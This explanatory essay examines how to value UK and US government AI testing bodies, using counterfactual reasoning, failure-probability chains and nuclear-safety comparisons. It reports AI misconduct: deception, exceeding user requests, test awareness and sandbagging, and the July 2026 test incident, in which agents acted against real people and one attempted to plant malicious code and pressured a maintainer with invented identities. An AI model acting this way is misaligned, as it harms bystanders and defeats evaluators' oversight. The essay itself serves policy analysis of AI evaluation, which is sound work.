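# Why government AI testing bodies are hard to value: paying for harms that do not happen

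## Government testing of AI models and the problem of valuing prevention

The prevention problem is the difficulty of justifying spending whose success is a harm that does not occur. Fire inspectors and flood engineers have long faced it. Since 2023, it has also applied to a new kind of public body, the government institute that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain and the United States each have one. If such an institute prevents a cyberattack or accident, the officials who set its budget have no event to count.

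A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI products did one job. A model that counted as frontier in 2023 would not count now, and a body that tests frontier models has to start again with each release.

### What an evaluation is and what it costs

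An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. When Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) founded its institute, it planned to test four things: abilities that would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon; effects on society, such as manipulation and bias; the strength of a system's safeguards; and abilities that could let a system escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself (DSIT, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). The minister in charge later narrowed the list, telling the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would leave bias and freedom of speech to others and concentrate on risks with security implications, with a new team for criminal misuse (Kyle, 2025).

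Government testing bodies typically report what AI models are able to do. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of 2023 could manage cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 models began to complete tasks that usually require ten or more years of experience. Such findings are useful, but they fall short of forecasting harm because they do not establish who would use the ability, against whom, or whether the defence would hold.

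Evaluation infrastructure is the staff, computing power, test suites, secure facilities and access agreements that evaluations need. Staff are expensive because AI companies also want to hire people who can design hard tests for frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute still recruits staff despite paying less than the private sector. Some of the work also requires access to secrets. When the institute was founded, DSIT argued that only governments can run tests on national security questions, because testers need information that governments do not share.

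The result of a test depends on how much computing power the testers buy. A model works through a long task by producing text in small units called tokens, each of which uses computing time, and most tests stop the model after a fixed number of tokens. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that scores rose as researchers raised this limit. Around 8% of the narrow hacking tasks in the study were solved only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. One larger exercise would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

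The researchers also estimated the length of hacking task, measured in human working time, that the best models complete with 80% reliability. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. An institute that could afford only the smaller test would have told ministers that the models were far weaker than they were. An underfunded test can therefore give false reassurance, which is worse than yielding little information. But a larger budget does not always change the result. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token allowance.

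The same work points to rising testing costs. The institute estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. Adequate tests need more tokens as models take on longer tasks, but each token is getting cheaper.

Testing bodies need secure facilities because a test of dangerous behaviour can itself go wrong. On 28 July 2026, security staff at Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, the AI agents in the test (models that act on a computer with little supervision) had taken action against real people and organisations without authorisation. The testers had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to learn what the models could do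 without restraints. Anyone who tests that way has to pay for containment and for people to monitor the traffic.

Test suites and the software that runs them take skilled labour to build, but others can reuse them at little cost. The British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers use it. Part of the benefit of British spending therefore appears in other organisations' results, which makes the value of that spending harder to trace.

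That leaves access. The companies own the models, and an institute that wants to examine one before its release needs the company's agreement.

### The British and American institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to succeed the smaller Frontier AI Taskforce, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the abbreviation. Its founding mission was to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid advances in AI. Success at this is hard to value because there is no record of the surprises that did not happen.

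The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the centre's evaluations would concentrate on what Lutnick called "demonstrable risks", meaning cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI remains the most convenient name for it.

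Both bodies test models and advise on what they find, but neither licenses models, and companies take part voluntarily. DSIT wrote in 2023 that AISI "is not a regulator", that it would not declare any system safe, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. NIST (2025) described CAISI as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research, which describes a service.

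That arrangement failed temporarily in September 2026 when, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI had no legal power to demand access, which returned after 17 days. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still offering companies the institute's help with independent evaluation but not requiring them to accept it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

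British ministers like to compare AISI to an older body, the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, cited it as proof that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison fits AISI's expertise but not its powers, because Parliament had given the factory inspectors a law to enforce. The European Union's AI Office is closer to the inspectorate in this respect. It belongs to the European Commission, which can evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and fine companies that break the rules. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies that resemble AISI.

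These organisations are small. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI accounted for less than half of one per cent of the roughly £15.5 billion that DSIT and the bodies it funds spent in 2025–26.

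### Output, outcome and counterfactual

Suppose a city fire inspector visits a restaurant, finds the kitchen's exhaust duct thick with grease, and orders the owner to clean it. The owner does, and the restaurant does not burn down.

The inspector's outputs are easy to list: one visit, one fault, one order. An output is anything a body produces, such as inspections, tests or reports. An outcome is the change in the world the body exists to bring about, which here means fewer fires and fewer deaths. To work out the outcome of the inspection, the city needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. The duct might have caught fire the following week, it might have stayed greasy and harmless for years, or the owner might already have booked a cleaner. The city cannot tell which is true, because in each case it sees only that the restaurant is still standing.

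Let H₀ be the harm that would occur without a programme and H₁ the harm that occurs with it. The harm prevented is H₀ − H₁, but only H₁ is observable because the programme went ahead. If H₁ is zero, the harm prevented equals H₀, which could be nothing or a catastrophe.

A city can partly measure how well fire inspections prevent fires, because fires are common. It can inspect some streets and not others, then compare how many fires each group has over a few years. An AI testing body cannot make this comparison. There are few frontier models, the harms that most worry governments are rare or have never happened, and companies usually release a model in many countries at once, which leaves no unaffected population for comparison. A fire inspector can also order a hazard fixed, while AISI can only tell the company what it found.

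In its annual report for 2025–26, Britain's DSIT (2026) credits AISI with several outputs: tests of more than 30 advanced models, a published report on trends, and access agreements with the major developers. The department places this work under the outcome "technology you can trust", which it tracks with a single indicator, the share of adults who say they came across potentially harmful material online in the previous four weeks. The quality of AISI's work would hardly affect that share, which was 66% in the summer of 2025, down from 68% a year before.

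The same report has a small example of the missing counterfactual. DSIT states that its principal risks, which are mostly departmental matters such as service outages and university closures, mostly did not occur during the year, and it attributes this largely to "the effective application of mitigations and governance". It had rated one of them, outages of public services lasting days or weeks, as "very likely". Good management may have prevented such an outage, but the rating may also have been too high, or the department may have been lucky. The report does not include enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

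Outside assessments have the same gap. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective", citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found, the tools others have adopted from it, and the talented people it has drawn into government. These are good signs, and the vulnerabilities come closest to an outcome, but finding a flaw prevents harm only if somebody fixes it and an attacker would otherwise have used it. The Associated Press reports that CAISI, the American body, has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders now have trouble counting even its outputs.

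### The preparedness paradox

Successful preparation makes the threat look exaggerated, an effect called the preparedness paradox. The usual example is the year 2000 bug. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared the programs would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years and enormous sums on repairs. In January 2000 there were only scattered, mostly minor failures, and many people decided that the alarm had been false.

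The engineers replied that the failures were minor because of the repairs. Sceptics pointed out that some countries that had repaired much less also had little trouble. An uneventful January is consistent with both accounts. The paradox therefore explains why a successful programme may lose support, but it cannot show that a given programme was successful. If an agency cited every quiet year as proof that it was working, no quiet year could count as evidence against that claim.

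At the end of 2026, the paradox is working in reverse for AI testing bodies. Visible failures strengthen the case for a body meant to prevent them, whether or not it could have stopped these particular ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the decision to found AISI looks shrewder every day, citing a run of headlines about AI agents hacking governments and terrorists trying to misuse language models. Burnham made his November appeal shortly after an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that, he said, AI tools appeared to have enabled.

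### Three separate questions

Arguments about funding these institutes tend to conflate whether prevention happened, what it was worth, and whether anyone will pay for it. These are separate questions, because a programme may prevent harm at a cost greater than the harm, be well worth its cost and still lose its funding, or be generously funded for decades and prevent nothing.

Showing that testing prevented harm requires knowing what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that, so people look for substitutes, such as leading indicators and near misses. A leading indicator is something measurable now that is thought to predict later harm, such as the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they offer more to learn from if somebody reports them.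 Britain was only beginning to consider how companies might report them when the Cabinet Office published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* in October 2026.

One way to value prevention is to estimate the value of information, which is how much better a decision can be expected to turn out because the people making it know a test result first. A test that could not change anyone's decision has no value in this sense. Another way is break-even analysis, which works out how much harm a programme must prevent to cover its cost. DSIT's annual report gives an estimate of nearly £15 billion for Britain's yearly losses to cyberattacks. On that figure, AISI, which costs £66 million a year, would pay for itself by reducing those losses by a little under half of one per cent, even if it had no other benefit. The calculation provides no evidence that AISI achieves this reduction.

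Funding depends on politics and institutions, so even a convincing estimate of value does not guarantee it. Most public bodies rely on appropriations, money that a legislature grants for a stated period and can decline to renew. Some regulators instead collect user fees from the firms they regulate. AISI and CAISI regulate no one, so they have no such firms to charge.

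## From a test result to a harm that does not happen

Even a well-run test of an AI model prevents harm only if several conditions hold. The testing body has to get access to the model, its test has to find a real flaw, and someone has to act on the finding. The flaw must also be one that the developer would otherwise have missed and that would have caused harm if left in place.

An institute can document from its own files that it had access to a model, found a flaw and saw it fixed. But it has no record of what the developer would have missed without the institute's test, or what an attacker would have done if the flaw had remained.

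### Where the chain breaks

Access depends on the companies' goodwill, as AISI found when it lost access to new models for 17 days in September 2026. Access can also be partial. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes pre-release tests on a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that its developer, Anthropic, had saved during training. The version that the public receives may behave differently. Safeguards can change too. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026), which describes the tests on two models released that June, Anthropic had to amend it because the company had changed how one of the safeguards worked. A test before release also comes too late to prevent harm that starts inside the company, where staff may already be using the model for research.

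Once testers have a model, they may miss what is wrong with it. Ability is easier to test, since a model that completes a hacking task has shown that it can. To test alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended, testers have to establish whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance. AISI calls these tests "still nascent". A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic reported that its June models did so at significant rates and did not always mention it in their written reasoning. AISI's director has described experiments to detect sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities from testers (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*).

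A finding has no effect until somebody uses it, and developers sometimes do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers found universal jailbreaks, methods of getting a model past its safeguards on many kinds of request, and how the company improved its filters as a result. Beaumont writes that AISI's work with Anthropic and with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and that the institute helped to fix critical ones, but he does not say how many were fixed. He also counts 62,000 vulnerabilities from a single exercise with the security company Gray Swan, so he evidently uses the word for findings of very different importance.

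Confidentiality makes it harder to turn findings into repairs. An institute has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, since publication would help attackers. But other developers whose models share the flaw may then never learn of it, and outsiders cannot check whether the company the institute informed has fixed it.

Other testers are often looking for the same flaws as AISI. Anthropic's own staff, several other external testers and participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they report, also attacked the hacking safeguards on Anthropic's June models. If three other groups work independently and each has a one in three chance of finding a given flaw, the probability that all three miss it is (2/3)³, or about 0.3. Each additional group lowers that probability. AISI's credit for a discovery therefore shrinks as developers test more thoroughly, even if its own work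 is just as good.

Credit is hard to assign when two testers find the same flaw. Neither made a difference alone, because the other would have found it anyway, but if neither had tested, the flaw would have stayed hidden. If the developer would have found the flaw three months later, the institute still deserves some credit for shortening the time in which attackers could use it. A government institute can reduce overlap with other testers by working in areas where secret information gives it an advantage, such as weapons.

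Even a flaw that only the institute would have found may never have hurt anyone. An attacker who meets a well-defended model can switch to another, so a repair removes only the advantage the first model had over the next best. In Anthropic's tests of skills such as turning a software weakness into a working attack, the strongest of its June models scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which the public could already use. Repairing the safeguards around that ability could therefore deny attackers a good deal at the time, but much less once another company released a comparable model with weaker safeguards. This objection applies only to deliberate misuse, because accidental damage involves no attacker who could switch models.

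### The chain as a product of probabilities

Take a serious flaw that exists in some frontier model. Let *a* be the probability that the institute has access to that model, *d* the probability that it then detects the flaw, and *r* the probability that someone repairs the flaw in response. Let *u* be the probability that nobody else would have found it in time, and *h* the probability that it would have led to harm. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions held. The probability that the institute prevents a harm is then

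a × d × r × u × h.

Suppose *a* is 0.8, *d* is 0.5, *r* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.3. These numbers are invented, but none is especially pessimistic. Before accounting for harm, the product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06. Out of 100 serious flaws, 80 are in models that the institute can test. It finds 40 of those, and developers repair 20, but the developers or other testers would have found 14 of those 20 anyway. The institute could truthfully report 40 discoveries and 20 repairs, but it would deserve credit for only 6 of the repairs.

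Not every flaw would have led to harm, which reduces the figure again. If each of those 6 flaws had a one in ten chance of causing a harmful event, the institute has prevented an average of 0.6 harmful events. That may still be worth a great deal if the events are large enough.

Because the terms multiply, doubling any of them doubles the result, but access has little room to improve. Perfect access would raise the 6% only to 7.5%, while raising *u* from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise it to 12%. An institute with numbers like these would gain more by looking for flaws that developers overlook than by negotiating access to the last few models, provided that the overlooked flaws were no harder to find or repair.

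Multiplying the factors also compounds the uncertainty in them. Suppose an official can say only that *a* lies between 0.6 and 0.95, *d* between 0.3 and 0.7, *r* between 0.3 and 0.8 and *u* between 0.1 and 0.6. The product then lies between about 0.5% and 32%, a roughly sixtyfold range, and the official still has to estimate *h*.

Testers could narrow part of that range at little expense. If AISI and a developer examined the same model separately and then compared their lists of flaws, the overlap would give them an estimate of *u*. Suppose AISI found 40 flaws and the developer had already found 28 of them. The other 12 are 30% of AISI's list, so *u* is at most 0.3, and less if the developer or somebody else would have found some of the 12 soon afterwards. The comparison also helps to estimate *d*. If the developer's list held 56 flaws and AISI found 28 of those, AISI's detection rate would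 be about one half. That estimate is probably too high, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones.

The formula leaves out some of a testing body's effects. Developers may test more carefully because they expect an outsider to check, and they may use the institute's free software to do it. Neither effect appears in a list of the institute's discoveries. But a company might also cut back its own testing because it expects the government to catch what it misses.

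### Two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked work in areas such as hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of these and went only to a small group of vetted partners. A week later, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

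In the same debate, one peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards before the launch, including some that could have exposed instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model anyway, and wanted AISI to have the legal power to delay such releases. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but did not address the claim about what it found.

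If the peer was right, the testers got the access they needed and found flaws, but it is unclear whether Anthropic fixed them. The release does not settle this, because Anthropic could have launched the model after fixing the flaws or after judging the remaining ones tolerable. Anthropic itself described breaking its hacking safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

The minister described another way a test can prevent harm. After testing the models, the government worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's public authority on computer security, to advise companies and regulators on how to prepare. Such advice does not need the developer's cooperation after the test, but its effect is even harder to trace because the benefit is spread across thousands of organisations, many of which should already have been taking the same basic precautions.

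By the day of the debate, both models were temporarily unavailable worldwide after the US government intervened. One peer understood the reason to be security flaws in the model, but nobody in the debate said who had found them. Even when a government takes a powerful model off the market, the public may be unable to tell which tester, if any, deserves the credit.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

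In September 2026 a safety test visibly changed a release. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations, one testing whether a model stays within its authorised task and the other whether it reports what it has done.

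Most of the chain is on record in this case. The testers had access and found a problem, and the company acted on it at a commercial cost. But the testers were OpenAI's own. *u* would have been zero for a public institute that had found the same problem, and neither AISI nor CAISI can claim credit for the decision.

OpenAI had acted on its own findings before. In August it told Axios that its internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model, and that it was expanding its tests and pausing internal work that fell short of stricter security rules (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company had also stopped some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

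These decisions are evidence that a leading developer will sometimes find serious problems and accept delay because of them, which lowers any sensible estimate of *u*. They are weaker evidence about what developers miss, since a problem that OpenAI overlooked would not have led to an announcement. No one knows what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it.

### AISI's test incident of July 2026

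The worst failure of the AI Security Institute (AISI) is far better documented than any harm it has prevented. In a hacking exercise that went wrong in July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

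Both organisations published further accounts on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. It also noted that open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is. AISI (2026) examined how far alignment failures had contributed to the incident, alongside its own choices in setting up the test.

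In the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a flaw even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. A tester who dismissed the behaviour as play-acting could fail to report a flaw that the test had revealed.

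Tests before release had found part of the problem. In June Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in alignment, but noted that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. AISI, which had also tested the model, wrote after the incident that it had not anticipated the extent and severity of what the agents did.

The AI Security Institute said it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour. That is partly fair, because developers and other testers learned something important. But general security monitoring detected the activity after it had happened, and the institute accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

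The record of the failure includes dates, a count of actions and an identifiable person it nearly harmed, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported it the day AISI disclosed it. AISI has also helped developers find dozens of vulnerabilities, but none has a comparable record of an attack that would otherwise have happened. An institute that expects blame for accidents but no credit for preventing harm has a reason to run tamer tests. Tighter controls were clearly necessary after July, but if they make the tests less realistic, they will also lower the chance of detecting a flaw, and nobody will see the flaws that the institute then misses.

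### The year 2000 bug

The dispute over the year 2000 bug is a useful comparison because some groups prepared for the bug and others did not, whereas AI testing has no such groups to compare. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that American government and business would spend about $100 billion on the problem between 1995 and 2001. Worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

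Sceptics of Y2K spending cited countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, which had done little to prepare and escaped disaster. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary, also pointed to schools and small businesses in rich countries, many of which had prepared very little and had little trouble. That comparison is harder to dismiss than the one between countries, because small American firms operated in the same computerised economy as the large firms that had prepared.

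Defenders of the repairs replied that Russia, for one, ran fewer of its essential services on vulnerable software. They also argued that the unprepared had benefited from repairs that others paid for. When large customers paid a software supplier to correct a program, the supplier could send the same correction to customers in Italy or Korea, and a small firm might receive it in an ordinary update. If so, the comparison group had received many of the same repairs, and its quiet January is weak evidence of what would have happened without them.

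There was also some direct evidence of the danger, because engineers could set the clock forward on a test system and watch it fail. In 2000, a date fault that engineers had missed made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed until May. The case supports the engineers' view that date faults were dangerous, although the damage was local and far from the general breakdown that some people had predicted.

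Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides compare the repairs with different alternatives. If nobody had repaired anything, banks and government offices would very probably have had serious trouble. The sceptics had in mind a cheaper policy, in which organisations repaired their essential systems and fixed the rest as they broke. Compared with that policy, the later billions spent look much harder to defend. The value of AISI also depends on the alternative. The realistic one is that OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models, and AISI looks less valuable against that than against no testing.

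### Contribution analysis

Evaluators often have to judge programmes that have no comparison group. One method is contribution analysis, which John Mayne developed at Canada's audit office in the late 1990s. Evaluators use it to decide whether they can reasonably conclude that a programme contributed to a result, a more modest question than how much of the result it caused.

The evaluator states the causal question, then writes a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how the programme is supposed to produce its result. The theory includes the assumptions behind each step and other influences that might explain the same result. The evaluator assembles the existing evidence into what Mayne called a contribution story and asks where a sceptic would attack it. The evaluator then gathers more evidence on those weak points and revises the story to fit. Mayne thought it reasonable to claim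 that a programme had contributed to a result if the theory was plausible, the staff had carried out the planned work, the evidence confirmed the expected steps, and the evaluator had properly accounted for the other influences.

AISI's theory of change is a chain of steps from access to prevented harm. The minister's statement and the system card are good evidence that AISI had access to Anthropic's June models and tested them. Anthropic's earlier account of improving its filters makes it plausible that the company acts on what AISI reports. But when a flaw is repaired, Anthropic's own staff or the bug bounty may have found it first. An evaluator could check this if AISI and Anthropic kept a dated log of who reported each flaw, when Anthropic first knew of it, when the repair went in, and whether the attack still worked afterwards. An independent auditor could inspect the log without publishing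 the flaws.

The method has serious limits. It does not estimate the size of a contribution, so a finance ministry cannot use it to judge whether £66 million a year is too much or too little. It also relies heavily on the evaluator's judgement. People who run a programme can usually give a persuasive account of its effects, and an evaluator can rule out only the rival explanations that somebody has thought of. Evidence for the early steps may make the whole account seem better supported than it is. For AISI, there is almost no evidence for the last step, from a repaired flaw to a harm that does not occur.

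Contributing to a result also differs from making a difference to it. In his later work, Mayne described a programme as a necessary part of a package of causes that together produced the result, but accepted that another package might have produced it too. On that view, AISI contributes to a repair whenever its report prompts the developer to act, even if the company's own testers would have found the flaw the following week. A budget office that wants to know what it would lose by closing the institute needs an estimate of *u*, but a sound contribution story can be consistent with almost any value of *u*.

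## What a record without disasters can show

AISI's first three years have passed without an AI catastrophe of the kind its founders feared. This is very weak evidence that the institute prevents harm, although a minister could present it as a sign that testing works. Some simple statistics show how weak the evidence is.

### The rule of three

Suppose disasters happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ a year. The number of disasters in T years then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the probability of having none is e^(−λT). To find the rate at which T quiet years would be a 5% fluke, set that probability to 0.05 and solve for λ:

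e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T.

The statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/T on the yearly rate of disasters after T years without one. Three such years give a bound of one disaster a year, so AISI has not existed long enough to rule out a rate that high. Lowering the bound to one disaster in 50 years would take 150 years without a disaster.

Doctors have the same problem with rare complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, counting operations instead of years. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular complication can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3%.

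The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so it does not show that one AI disaster a year is likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three as pessimistic and warns that it misleads people who compare risks calculated in different ways. If an official used the rule for AI disasters and an ordinary average for floods, AI would look worse partly because its record is shorter.

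### Detecting a halved rate

Showing that a programme made a difference takes far longer. Suppose that AI disasters would happen once every 50 years without AISI, and that AISI halves that rate. Suppose also, very generously, that the evaluator knows the exact rate without AISI. The evaluator would still have to wait roughly 900 years to have at most a 5% chance of crediting a useless programme and about an 80% chance of recognising one that works this well.

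Over 910 years, the old rate would produce 18.2 disasters on average, and 11 or fewer only 5% of the time. The evaluator therefore credits the programme if there are 11 or fewer. The halved rate would produce 9.1 on average, and 11 or fewer about 79% of the time.

The evaluator needs enough events, and a longer record helps only because it can include more of them. If the harm occurred once a week instead of once in 50 years, the same test would take about four months. Regulators of roads and medicines can measure some of their own effects because the harms they try to prevent happen often.

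A short record should still shift opinion a little. The probability of three years without a disaster is 94% at the old rate and 97% at the halved rate. An official who first thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance that AISI halved the rate at just under 51%.

All these calculations assume a constant rate, which is unrealistic for AI because developers replace their best models every few months. If the rate changes, the rule of three limits only the expected total over the whole period. For example, if the danger doubles each year, the yearly rates are *r*, 2*r* and 4*r*. Three years without a disaster then imply that 7*r* is at most 3, so the rate could be as high as 1.7 disasters a year in the third year and 3.4 in the fourth. The danger may also be falling as defences improve, but three years without a disaster cannot show whether it is. The record for a model that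 has been public for three months covers only a quarter of a year, so its upper bound is 12 disasters a year.

### Building the risk from its parts

Engineers sometimes calculate the probability of a disaster from the failure rates of parts, instead of waiting to see how often disasters happen. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, became prominent with the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on the study for three years.

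The team used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces back to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to know their approximate failure rates, so an analyst can estimate the chance that a whole system fails even if it never has. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the event tree gives the chance of that accident, and adding up the paths that end in melted fuel gives the chance of a core melt.

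Rasmussen's team put that chance at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reactors of this type had then run for a combined total of only about 200 years, and no fuel had melted. By the rule of three, that record could support only an upper bound of about one in 67 per reactor per year. The team's estimate was 300 times lower, so nearly all the reassurance came from its model.

In March 1979, fuel melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the end of 2024, American reactors had operated for 4,973 reactor-years, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025). At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 22%. One melt is therefore weak evidence against the study's rate but does not refute it.

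The world record looks worse, but how much worse depends on how one counts accidents. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) lists eight commercial reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years, or one in about 1,900. If Rasmussen's rate were right and accidents were independent, the chance of eight or more would be less than two in a million. But one tsunami wrecked three of the eight, at Fukushima in 2011, and others on the list had designs that Rasmussen did not study. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) leaves out the smaller accidents and counts between three and five. If Fukushima counts once, the total is three, and the chance of at least that many in 15,000 reactor-years at Rasmussen's rate is about 4%. After half a century of nuclear power, the evidence against his estimate still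 ranges from overwhelming to modest.

Fukushima also shows how such models go wrong. Raju supposes that each of the site's 13 backup diesel generators has a one in ten chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing 12 together would be about one in 100 billion, but the tsunami disabled 12 at once. Multiplying small probabilities is reliable only if the failures have no common cause, and an analyst may not think of every possible common cause.

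The Atomic Energy Commission, which began the study and promoted nuclear power, also wanted the estimate to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. According to the NRC's short official history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, an outside committee later praised the method but attacked "indefensible" calculations and a summary that ignored the uncertainty. The NRC disavowed the summary. Two months later, the Three Mile Island accident began with a small loss of coolant and operators' errors, both of which the study had identified as important sources of risk. The study was better at finding weak points than at estimating total risk, and regulators revived the method largely to find weak points.

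An AI testing body could draw similar trees for, say, an attack on a hospital network, but it would lack the failure rates. Nobody knows how often a person who gets past a model's safeguards goes on to attack anyone, and attackers, unlike pumps, look for the weakest route. A risk model would count as evidence of prevention only if it predicted the more frequent steps along the way, such as how many people attempt an intrusion with a given model and how many succeed, and how those numbers would change after a repair. Without such checks, its builders could get almost any total by choosing their assumptions. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted a low number, a testing body asking for money would benefit from a high one.

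### Counting near misses

Since 1979 the NRC has used its risk models to score real events as well as hypothetical ones. Staff search operating reports for accident precursors, events that went some of the way towards a melted core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that they rank an event such as a power failure by the probability that core damage would have followed, and an equipment outage by how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

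The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* illustrates the method with an emergency pump that turns out to have been broken for six months. To use invented numbers, suppose a plant has two such pumps, either of which can cool the core, and needs them once in 50 years. Each fails one time in 100, independently of the other. The yearly chance of a meltdown is 1/50 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 500,000. With one pump broken, it is 1/50 × 1/100, or one in 5,000. The six months therefore carried a risk of about one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. The NRC would have a number for how close the plant came to a meltdown, even though nothing happened.

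In 2024 American nuclear plants filed 165 event reports. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, reports that NRC staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 as potential accident precursors, numbers close to historical lows. A regulator can track figures like these from year to year, which it cannot do with meltdowns because they are so rare. The NRC lists preventing serious precursors among the goals in its budget request.

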